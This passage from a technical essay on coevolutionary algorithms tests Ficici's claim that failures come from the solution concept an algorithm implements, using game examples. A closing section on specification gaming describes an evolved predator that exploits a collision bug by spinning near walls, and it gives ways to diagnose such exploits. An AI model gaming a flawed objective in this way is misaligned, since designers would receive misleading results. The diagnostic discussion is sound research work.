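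Jaśkowski and colleagues define "implement" much more strictly. For them, an algorithm implements a solution concept only if its solutions never get worse by a measure based on that concept, which usually requires an unlimited archive. They conclude that practical algorithms formally implement no solution concept, although researchers may design them for one, and that ordinary coevolution wasn't designed for any known concept. By this definition, Ficici's claim that every coevolutionary algorithm implements some solution concept is false.

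A more useful definition of the implemented criterion, between these two, is what the algorithm would settle on if it had exact scores, every relevant test and as much search as it needed. A designer can sometimes derive this from the rules for scoring, selection and pairing before running the algorithm. If a failure comes from a mismatch between this criterion and the designer's goal, it should remain as the search gets stronger, and changing the criterion alone should remove it.

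The thesis holds up well in several cases where researchers derived the outcome this way, without relying on a failed run. The analysis of Hawk-Dove predicts which selection rules will miss the mixed equilibrium even with an infinite population. Similar reasoning explains why averaging favours the wrong team in the climbing game, and why copying the most profitable firm leads away from the Nash output in the Cournot market. Ficici also used the conventional algorithm's solution concept to derive that the solutions the algorithm reports needn't keep improving.

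The thesis fits other cases poorly. Williams's version with all 676 points failed every time, even though its criterion selects the exact formula. Disengaged populations give every candidate the same score, so no criterion can rank them. Benford and Lehre's results also fit poorly, because they show that mutation strength alone can determine whether an equilibrium survives.

Ficici's claim about causes is therefore best treated as a hypothesis that a designer can check for each failure, and it will sometimes be wrong. It is most convincing for cycling in games with no single best strategy, and for failures caused by averaging when the goal is something else. It explains only part of over-specialisation and forgetting, and very little of disengagement. Some algorithms keep cycling however much search they get, so they have no implemented criterion in the middle sense.

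### Is a wrong target also specification gaming?

A broad definition of specification gaming includes optimising for the wrong target, so it covers the run that maximised the average payoff and reported A. It is still useful to distinguish an error in the payoffs from an error in how the algorithm combines them.

The two errors need different repairs. Suppose a simulated predator evolves to spin near walls because the program wrongly registers a touch whenever the predator does so. The designer has to correct the collision code, then rerun the evaluation. In the run that reported A because of averaging, the code needs no correction, and the designer can keep all the recorded payoffs.

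Strengthening the search distinguishes weak search from a wrong criterion or a faulty simulator. It should help if the population hasn't found a good candidate, but with either of the other two errors it makes the algorithm better at optimizing for the wrong thing. A rising internal score with a falling external score isn't enough to tell which of those two errors is responsible.

Trying to predict the winner in advance helps to tell a wrong target from an exploited flaw. If the payoffs are right, anyone who knows the criterion and the table can work out that A will win with an average of 6.67. More search will confirm that prediction, and the external score will settle at A's true worst case of 0. If the simulator has an unknown flaw, the designer can't predict the winner from the intended rules. The predator that spins near walls might not appear for thousands of generations, and until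 then a weak search could produce only predators that follow those rules. A stronger search would then turn an apparent success into a failure, with catches that should be impossible under the intended rules.

The designer should inspect a few surprising encounters before changing the algorithm. Replaying the winner's best results in an independent version of the game can reveal incorrect payoffs. If the replay confirms the payoffs, the designer can rescore the saved candidates by the intended criterion, which requires no new encounters when the results are on file. If a discarded candidate then scores better than the winner, this suggests that the algorithm selected by the wrong criterion. If none does, the designer can search for new tests that defeat the winner, and spend more computation on finding candidates only after adding those tests.
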